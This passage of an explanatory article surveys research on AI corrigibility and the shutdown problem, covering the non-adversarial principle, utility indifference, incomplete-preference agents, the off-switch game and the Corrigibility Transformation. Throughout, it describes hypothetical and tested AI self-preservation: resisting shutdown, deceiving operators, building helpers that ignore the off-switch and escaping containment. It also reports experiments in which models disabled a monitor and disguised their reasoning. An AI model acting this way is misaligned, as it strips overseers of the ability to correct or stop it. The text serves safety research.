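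Yudkowsky answered that they might disagree about whether advanced agents will be consequentialists, or will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He expected that they would, and thought Christiano would say no and point to "approval agents", his own design for AIs that choose actions their overseer would rate highly. Yudkowsky bet that these agents would turn out to maximise something too once somebody worked out their architecture in detail. He said he would edit the page to make clear that the problem depends on such maximising, in a domain where nobody can write down the relevant values exactly.

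Christiano was right about the form of current systems, since developers do not write a language model's goals as a utility function with a list of penalties. Yudkowsky's question remains open, however, because reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour scores well. A model can therefore learn to search for high-scoring plans even if nobody has written down a goal for it.

### Not running the search

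Instead of better patches, Yudkowsky proposes a rule for the whole design. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, the human operators and the AI should never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, the designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and then how to guard the switch.

The argument against patching starts from the designers' responsibility for everything that happens inside the computer, since all of it follows from something they set in motion, even when the AI rewrites its own code. If part of the program is looking for a way to outwit them, they have already made a mistake, and the search wastes computing power even if it finds nothing. Adding another part to counteract that search would be like building a toaster with one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it down again.

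A second argument is that it is hard for designers to know whether a patch will work. Suppose they try to keep an AI off the internet by disconnecting its computers. If the AI seeks access, they are running a search for routes to the internet and counting on that search to fail. To be confident that it will, they would have to rule out every route that a possibly superhuman search might consider. Yudkowsky mentions an AI that produces mobile phone signals by timing its memory accesses, and one that talks its operators into letting it out, but he adds that people already know to consider any route they can write down.

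Containment has since failed in practice. According to Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, OpenAI confirmed earlier that year that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows the danger of relying on a capable system not to find a way out, though it doesn't establish that the models were resisting correction.

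Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to keep such an AI from doing harm. A directed AI with full internet access uses it well, because it wants good outcomes and understands which actions lead to them. A limited AI does not use the access, because its programmers have not approved the internet as a topic for it to think about. Opposing an AI means assuming it would misuse the internet and trying to stop it, for example by disconnecting its computers and putting the processors in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

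Under the non-adversarial principle, designers should rely on directing and limiting, and work as if every opposing measure had already failed. They should design the AI as if it will unexpectedly get internet access, but still disconnect it and perhaps install a lever that cuts the electricity, since their design may contain an error they have missed. Yudkowsky compares these precautions to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but they don't consider a meltdown acceptable because the shell is there. If an AI does try to escape, its operators should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

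LeCun puts much more weight on opposing a dangerous machine. He says that even the most intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. He also expects a second machine, built only to neutralise the dangerous one, to win if it has similar resources. These arguments support having fallbacks more strongly than they support depending on them, because operators would have to notice the danger in time and have kept the second machine on their side.

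### What a shutdown button would need

The principle turns out to be very demanding for even a simple device. Suppose a button suspends an AI by saving its state to disk. Arbital lists what the designers must ensure:

- The AI wants the button to exist.
- It wants to be suspended once someone presses the button.
- It wants the button to reflect whatever the operators decide, including when they change their minds.
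- It does not want to influence that decision in either direction.
- It does not want anything other than an orderly suspension to happen, or not happen, after the press.

These are all ways of directing the AI. The designers could instead try limiting it, by building an AI that never thinks or plans about the button and whose plans don't indirectly account for the button either.

Meeting one requirement at a time moves the AI's incentive to resist correction somewhere else. If the designers add a bonus for having a shutdown button, the coffee-fetching AI will keep the button and try to make sure that nobody presses it. If they then make it want the button pressed whenever the operators want it pressed, it gains by changing what the operators want, perhaps by reassuring them or hiding evidence that would have worried them. If they also make it want to shut down after the button is pressed,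 it can do so and still get the coffee by building a second agent beforehand to finish the errand.

Limiting is also difficult, because the button exists and the best explanation of what the AI observes will include it. A general search for good explanations will tend to produce some internal representation of the button, and Yudkowsky knows of no reliable way to prevent this by dividing the world into permitted and forbidden subjects.

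In each case, a search people want includes searches they don't want. An AI that can search for every way to get coffee will also search for ways to stay switched on while getting it. Yudkowsky calls implementing the non-adversarial principle "a major open problem".

### What developers write down now

Without a formal solution, developers have turned to written rules. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the code forbids the models to resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people, to expand the goals that operators give them, or to conceal their actions. Any AI systems they delegate work to must also obey shutdown instructions, which addresses the case of the second agent that finishes the coffee errand.

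Microsoft combines all three of Yudkowsky's approaches. Training models to accept shutdown is an attempt to direct them. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* favors systems that are mostly specific to one domain and kept "within limits", which resembles limiting, though a narrow product may still reason about its own off-switch. Classifiers, monitoring and incident response will operate alongside the draft code, according to Tilo's quotation from it, and these measures oppose a model that misbehaves anyway. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there are no results yet.

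Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a plain-language document meant to shape the models' character, has a section on being "broadly safe" that covers how Claude should defer to people. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* treats this description of the deference developers hope for as a substitute for the formal solution to corrigibility that researchers wanted and don't seem on track to get.

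Whether such a text averts the pressure depends on how training on it changes the model. Training might leave the model trying to finish its task and add a separate reluctance to break the rule, in which case the rule is a patch. Or training might change the aim itself, so that the model no longer aims to finish once its operators tell it to stop, and the pressure doesn't arise. The two models would behave identically wherever the rule plainly applies, but differently in cases its wording doesn't cover. Small changes of wording altered compliance a great deal in the shutdown experiments, which gives some reason to suspect a patch.

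The alignment researcher Max Harms thinks it is a mistake to mix deference with other aims. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues that nearly every training run rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. He proposes training an AI to defer to human control as its only objective, with no moral values and no separate goal of harmlessness, because any other goal can supply a reason to resist. If training succeeded, this would count as averting the AI's reasons to resist correction. But the AI would have no values of its own to stop it from helping a malicious operator.

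### Rejecting actions instead of perfecting goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about rules that an AI holds alongside other goals. He makes his case in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, where he helped write Claude's constitution. It responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training gives AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but would lead to catastrophe in a much more powerful system.

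Carlsmith finds the strange drives plausible. He also accepts that a superintelligence optimising hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would create a world of almost no value to humans. But he argues that a safe AI needs a strong enough motivation to reject "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than exactly the right long-term goals. Even perfect values wouldn't make an AI corrigible, since it would still have a reason to take control from fallible humans.

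This motivation concerns the action itself, not its results. A person who refuses to lie on principle may refuse even when the refusal will lead them to tell five lies later. Similarly, Carlsmith wants an AI to obey a shutdown instruction even though it will then be unable to obey any others. If it tried to maximise its obedience over time, it would have the same reason to avoid shutdown as the coffee-fetching AI.

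Carlsmith thinks such motivations can tolerate errors. Recognising a cat in an unusual photograph takes a less exact concept of "cat" than designing the most catlike image possible. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in some odd cases, and still be honest wherever it matters. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action. Carlsmith also points out that current models often behave well in situations unlike their training, and he complains that pessimists count the bad incidents as evidence but not the good ones.

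He concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and that those AIs will have some reason to seek power and avoid shutdown. For them, he defends something closer to patching than to averting. He names the nearest unblocked strategy as one of the two biggest problems; for example, an AI that won't lie may find a way to take over without lying.

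Designers must also decide how much weight to give the prohibition. A penalty of 50 units stops the coffee-fetching AI because disabling the button gains it only 18. If the errand were worth 1,000 instead of 100, disabling the button would gain it 0.2 × 990 = 198 units, and it would accept the penalty. Carlsmith doubts that absolute prohibitions are the answer, because an AI that is too averse to breaking a rule becomes much less useful.

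Carlsmith's reply to both problems relies partly on takeover being difficult. He says Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways, in which case even a slight desire for power would lead it to do so. An AI of intermediate ability might have only a few routes to takeover, each with a serious risk of failure, and a moderately strong aversion to rogue behaviour could then be enough to deter it. This argument is reasonable for less capable systems, and Carlsmith mainly intends it for them. He hopes such systems can help researchers find a better approach before anyone builds a superintelligence, and he calls relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives "extremely dangerous".

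Evidence from current models is limited because developers can train an AI safely only while it has no real opportunity to go rogue. They have to infer from its behaviour in training how it will behave once it has that opportunity. Carlsmith worries about an AI that behaves well in training in order to mislead them. Even an honest AI told to make money for ten years would need further instructions not to resist shutdown, not to stop its operators from changing their minds, and not to build successors that ignore them. He hopes to avoid an endless list by telling the AI to behave "corrigibly" and having other AIs search for gaps in the instructions. That would work only if the AI had learned the concept well enough to apply it to plans that neither its operators nor their AI helpers had thought of.

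## Designs meant to remove the reason to resist shutdown

Designers would not need a list of forbidden plans if the AI gained nothing by resisting. Researchers have mostly studied this possibility through a switch that moves an AI from one utility function, such as fetching coffee, to another, such as suspending itself safely. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets three requirements for this "switch problem":

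- The AI wants to keep the switch working, even if it can rewrite its own code.
- It does not try to prevent a press.
- It does not try to cause a press.

Adding a shutdown routine to the code fails the first requirement. An AI that still values only coffee would delete the routine, because shutting down would mean less coffee. Its utility function has to change too, so that it values coffee before the shutdown button is pressed and an orderly shutdown afterwards. The AI's incentives then depend on which value is larger. The coffee-fetching AI from earlier gets 100 for finishing the errand and 10 for shutting down, so it gains by preventing a press. If its designers raised the value of shutting down to 150, it would gain by getting the button pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that this is also dangerous, because an AI that can't reach its own button might do harm to make the programmers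 press it.

### Utility indifference

The obvious remedy is to make the AI value shutdown and continued operation equally. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turned against humanity. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it valued an explosion exactly as much as continuing to run. Armstrong showed how to correct a utility function to produce this indifference without first understanding everything the AI wants.

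Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to a shutdown button. Let U_N be the utility function for normal operation and U_S the one for shutdown. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

In the coffee example, the correction is 100 − 10 = 90. If the AI leaves the button alone, it expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (10 + 90) = 100. Disabling the button also yields 100, so the AI no longer gains 18 units by doing so. If disabling the button takes any effort, the AI will leave it alone.

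The correction has to change with circumstances. If it were fixed, an AI that came to expect more from its errand would again want to avoid shutdown. But a changing correction also removes the AI's reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Suppose the AI builds a helper robot to carry the cups, and making the helper obey the button causes a delay that lowers the errand's value by 1. With an obedient helper, the errand is worth 99, shutdown is worth 10 and the correction is 89, so the AI expects 99 whether or not the button is pressed. With a helper that ignores the button, the errand is worth 100, but a press would leave the helper running, which U_S might rate at −1,000. The correction rises to 1,100 to make up the difference, so the AI expects 100 either way and builds the disobedient helper. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the gain and however bad the result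 of a press. They add that a different version of Armstrong's method avoids this failure but still leads agents to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

Their own version has a similar flaw. Its correction makes the agent choose actions as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent values this plan at 10, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that couldn't build an arm might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

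If the switch led to a corrected goal instead of shutdown, a working version of indifference could also avert the pressures to deceive programmers about the AI's goal and to stop them from aborting a plan. It would not avert the pressures to self-improve, get around limits on capability or model people in detail.

### Fixed weights

Another approach is to give the two utility functions fixed weights, regardless of how likely a press is. Arbital's example uses 75% and 25%:

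0.75 × E[U_N | no press, a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press, a]

The AI can raise this total by choosing which outcomes lead to a press, though not just by changing the chance of a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The AI takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The asteroid then misses in every future without a press, and those futures still carry 75% of the weight, so the AI acts as if its commitment had cut the chance of a strike to 25%. By the same reasoning, it would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

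Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed that the AI look for an action that makes the assumed chance of a press correct. In the asteroid case, there may be no such action. If the AI assumes a 10% chance, its best plan is to press after a strike, which makes a press 99% likely. If it assumes a 99% chance, its best plan is to press after a miss, which makes a press 1% likely. Even a successful version of fixed weights would avert exactly the same pressures as indifference.

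Some simple learning programs tolerate interruption. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed that a standard Q-learner, which values each state by the best action available from it, doesn't learn to avoid being stopped. Arbital attributes this to the way the program calculates value, which assumes it will always take the best action next and so cannot account for interruptions. A more general AI would probably not have this limitation, and the result doesn't address the other five pressures.

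Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no solution to the shutdown problem yet existed. They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical choices might fix the coin problem. The disobedient helper seemed to them harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also could not say how many resources an agent should devote to keeping itself and its helpers stoppable. An agent that devotes none builds the disobedient helper, and one that puts this above everything else might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. The meaning of "shut down" is also unclear for an AI halfway through constructing a building, since stopping the machinery at once could hurt someone.

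*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proposes a safety layer for utility-maximising agents that gives them an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The proofs cover a large set of simulated worlds, but exclude hostile ones with forces strong enough to break the layer. The layer is meant to let authorised people change the agent's goals as well as stop it, so it is also relevant to the agent's reasons to deceive people and to resist having its plans aborted. It does not remove the agent's reasons to improve itself or to model humans.

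### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that explain why such designs are hard to find. They apply to a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers:

1. An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
2. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will usually have one of these preferences.
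3. An agent patient enough to give up something now for more later will sometimes pay to control the button, and a more patient agent will pay more.

Thornley illustrates the second theorem with an agent that discovers zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one. If the agent is indifferent between finding three facts in a short life and three in a long one, it must prefer four in a long life to three in a short one. It can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one.

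That conclusion depends on the agent's preferences being complete, which means that when it lacks a preference between two options, any improvement to one will make it prefer that one. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents with similar gaps. They would have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however much better one is.

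His example is an agent that wants only paperclips. It can allow a likely shutdown, or spend one paperclip's worth of resources on resisting:

| Choice | If it stops early | If it stops later | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting would, whether it stops early or late, so it allows shutdown. It behaves as if it could not affect how long it will run. It can still invest, for example by giving up $1 today for $3 tomorrow, because that trade pays off within a life of a given length.

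Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tested a way to train this behaviour. They put an agent through a series of identical-looking tasks and reduced its reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, which taught it to vary the length at random. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on simple choices of this kind, then let them raise their chance of being shut down later rather than sooner. Doing so raised their expected score but lowered their score for each length. After the training, Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The training therefore carried over to a new kind of choice, but a fully neutral agent would have a probability of zero. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score for every length.

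The proposal can reduce an agent's performance. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad describes a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button to add three more. An agent trained this way presses the button only half the time, even if the longer game offers far more coins. This loss is hard to avoid, because an agent willing to prolong its own operation for coins has a reason to resist shutdown. An operator who wants the longer game would have to arrange it for the agent.

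In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as a certainty. Because the agent ignores how likely it is to run for any given length of time, it may plan carefully for a future it will almost certainly never have.

Thornley discusses other gaps. A paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button just because that is the best site, so he suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down. An agent might also take successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful and will therefore make many more paperclips, so resisting looks better in the cases where it survives for a long time. Thornley replies that surviving after a tiny effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail.

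The proposal mainly addresses shutdown. It removes the agent's reason to sacrifice anything for a deception that would only prolong its life, but not for one that would protect its goal from being edited. It doesn't remove the pressures to prevent operators from aborting a plan, to escape limits on capability, to self-improve or to model humans. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't build helpers that resist shutdown. Thornley expects exact copies to inherit the agent's neutrality, and thinks humans would probably notice if it tried to train a different kind of agent.

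### Uncertainty about the goal

An AI might instead allow shutdown because it knows it could be wrong about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea in the "off-switch game" of 2017. Suppose the coffee-fetching AI wants whatever its operators want, but isn't sure what that is. It thinks there is an 80% chance that carrying on is worth 100 to them and a 20% chance that it is worth −200, while shutting down is worth 0. If it disables the button, it expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. If it leaves the button working and the operators know which case is true, they will press it only in the bad case, so the AI expects 0.8 × 100 = 80, which is 40 more than it expects from disabling the button.

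An AI that is uncertain about its goal has this reason to allow shutdown only while the operators know something it doesn't. It also has a reason to study people until it has learned all it can from them. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the AI becomes sure that carrying on is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 0, but still expects the operators to press the shutdown button 20% of the time. It would regard each press as a mistake. Leaving the button alone would be worth 80 on average and disabling it would be worth 100, so the AI would again have a reason to resist.

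This would do no harm if the AI had learned the right goal, but its designers may have given it the wrong rule for learning. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that should maximise people's inner satisfaction but has to find out what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would also resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it would treat their distress as dissatisfaction to manage rather than as evidence about whether satisfaction was the right goal.

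Thorstad defends the approach by comparing the AI to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. He argues that an urgent request to shut down is strong evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and that an AI that cares about people should give great weight to even a small chance of catastrophe. In his view, anyone who expects resistance must assume that the AI is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. This reply is reasonable for an AI that is roughly right about what people want, but it is less helpful when the AI is badly wrong, which is when operators most need a shutdown button.

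While the AI remains uncertain, it also has less reason to deceive its operators about its goal or stop them from aborting a plan, because their corrections are useful to it. However, it has more reason to model humans in as much detail as possible, because it is trying to learn their preferences. Self-improvement would help it learn faster, and it could see a limit on its capabilities as an obstacle to serving people well.

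More recent work combines uncertainty with other ideas. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds gaps in preferences like those Thornley proposes, and studies a game in which a robot serving a human can block the instruction to shut down or cause it to be given. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives an agent a small set of safety values instead of all human values. He proves that the agent is corrigible in one round of an off-switch game. He also limits the chance of a violation for agents that create other agents, which would address the pressure to make outside copies. The guarantee depends on how accurately the agent has learned those values.

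### Deference as the only goal

Max Harms proposes training an AI whose only goal is to defer to human control. This avoids the problem of full updating. The AI would still defer even if it knew everything about its operators' preferences, because satisfying them would not be its reason for deferring. Harms also hopes that small errors would correct themselves, because a nearly deferential AI would want to help its operators find and repair its remaining flaws.

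If training succeeded, this design would avert more of the six pressures than the other designs would. Deceiving its operators, secretly copying itself, protecting a plan from them and getting around their precautions would all conflict with the AI's one goal. It would improve itself only as far as they wanted. It would still have a reason to model humans, because it would have to understand its operators well to know what they would count as interference.

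The main difficulty is that nobody has an exact definition of deference for the AI to aim at. A slightly wrong version, such as "make sure the operators can always correct me", could become one more goal to maximise. The AI might confine its operators to keep them safe and available, or use all its resources to recheck its own off-switch. Harms's hope for self-correction also assumes that the initial error leaves the AI willing to accept repairs.

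### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson's design keeps the AI's original goal but changes how the AI earns reward for pursuing it. The AI may refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty, so it has no reason to disable shutdown buttons or deceive people. The reward for each action is the value the AI predicts that action would have under the original goal if the AI refused all updates, whether or not it actually refuses them. The AI also earns a small bonus for accepting updates.

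For the coffee-fetching AI, suppose that disabling the button costs 1 unit and the bonus is also 1:

| Plan | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee, refuse shutdown | 100 | 100 |
| Fetch coffee, accept shutdown | 82 | 101 |
| Disable the button first, refuse shutdown | 99 | 99 |
| Disable the button first, accept shutdown | 99 | 100 |

The AI goes directly to get the coffee and shuts down if anyone asks. It cares only about the reward for its current action, which it receives before acting, so it gains nothing by surviving to collect later rewards or by tampering with how it earns them. Hudson proves that until someone requests an update, the AI performs as well as it would have under the original goal, and that no other corrigible goal would do better by the original goal's standard.

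In an August 2026 revision of the paper, Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When their goal was simply to pass, they disabled the monitor in 73% of runs. With the transformed goal, they did so in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. This shows that the models could follow such a goal when told to, but Hudson leaves it to future experiments to test whether training would reliably instil it.

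The models still cheated in 92% of runs, as expected from the design. The transformation removes the incentives to resist shutdown, to deceive operators to avoid a change of goal, and to stop them from aborting a plan. It leaves in place any other behaviour the original goal favours, including self-improvement, escaping limits on capability and modelling humans. An action that blocks updates with no downside for the AI also scores as well as one that doesn't block them, so Hudson advises designers to give interference at least a slight downside.

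The basic version doesn't stop the AI from creating other agents that resist correction. Hudson's extension penalises actions that create such agents, but his proof assumes that the designers have a complete list of those actions. He suggests approximating the list with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This is another instance of the nearest unblocked strategy problem, because a capable AI might find an unlisted way to create such an agent.
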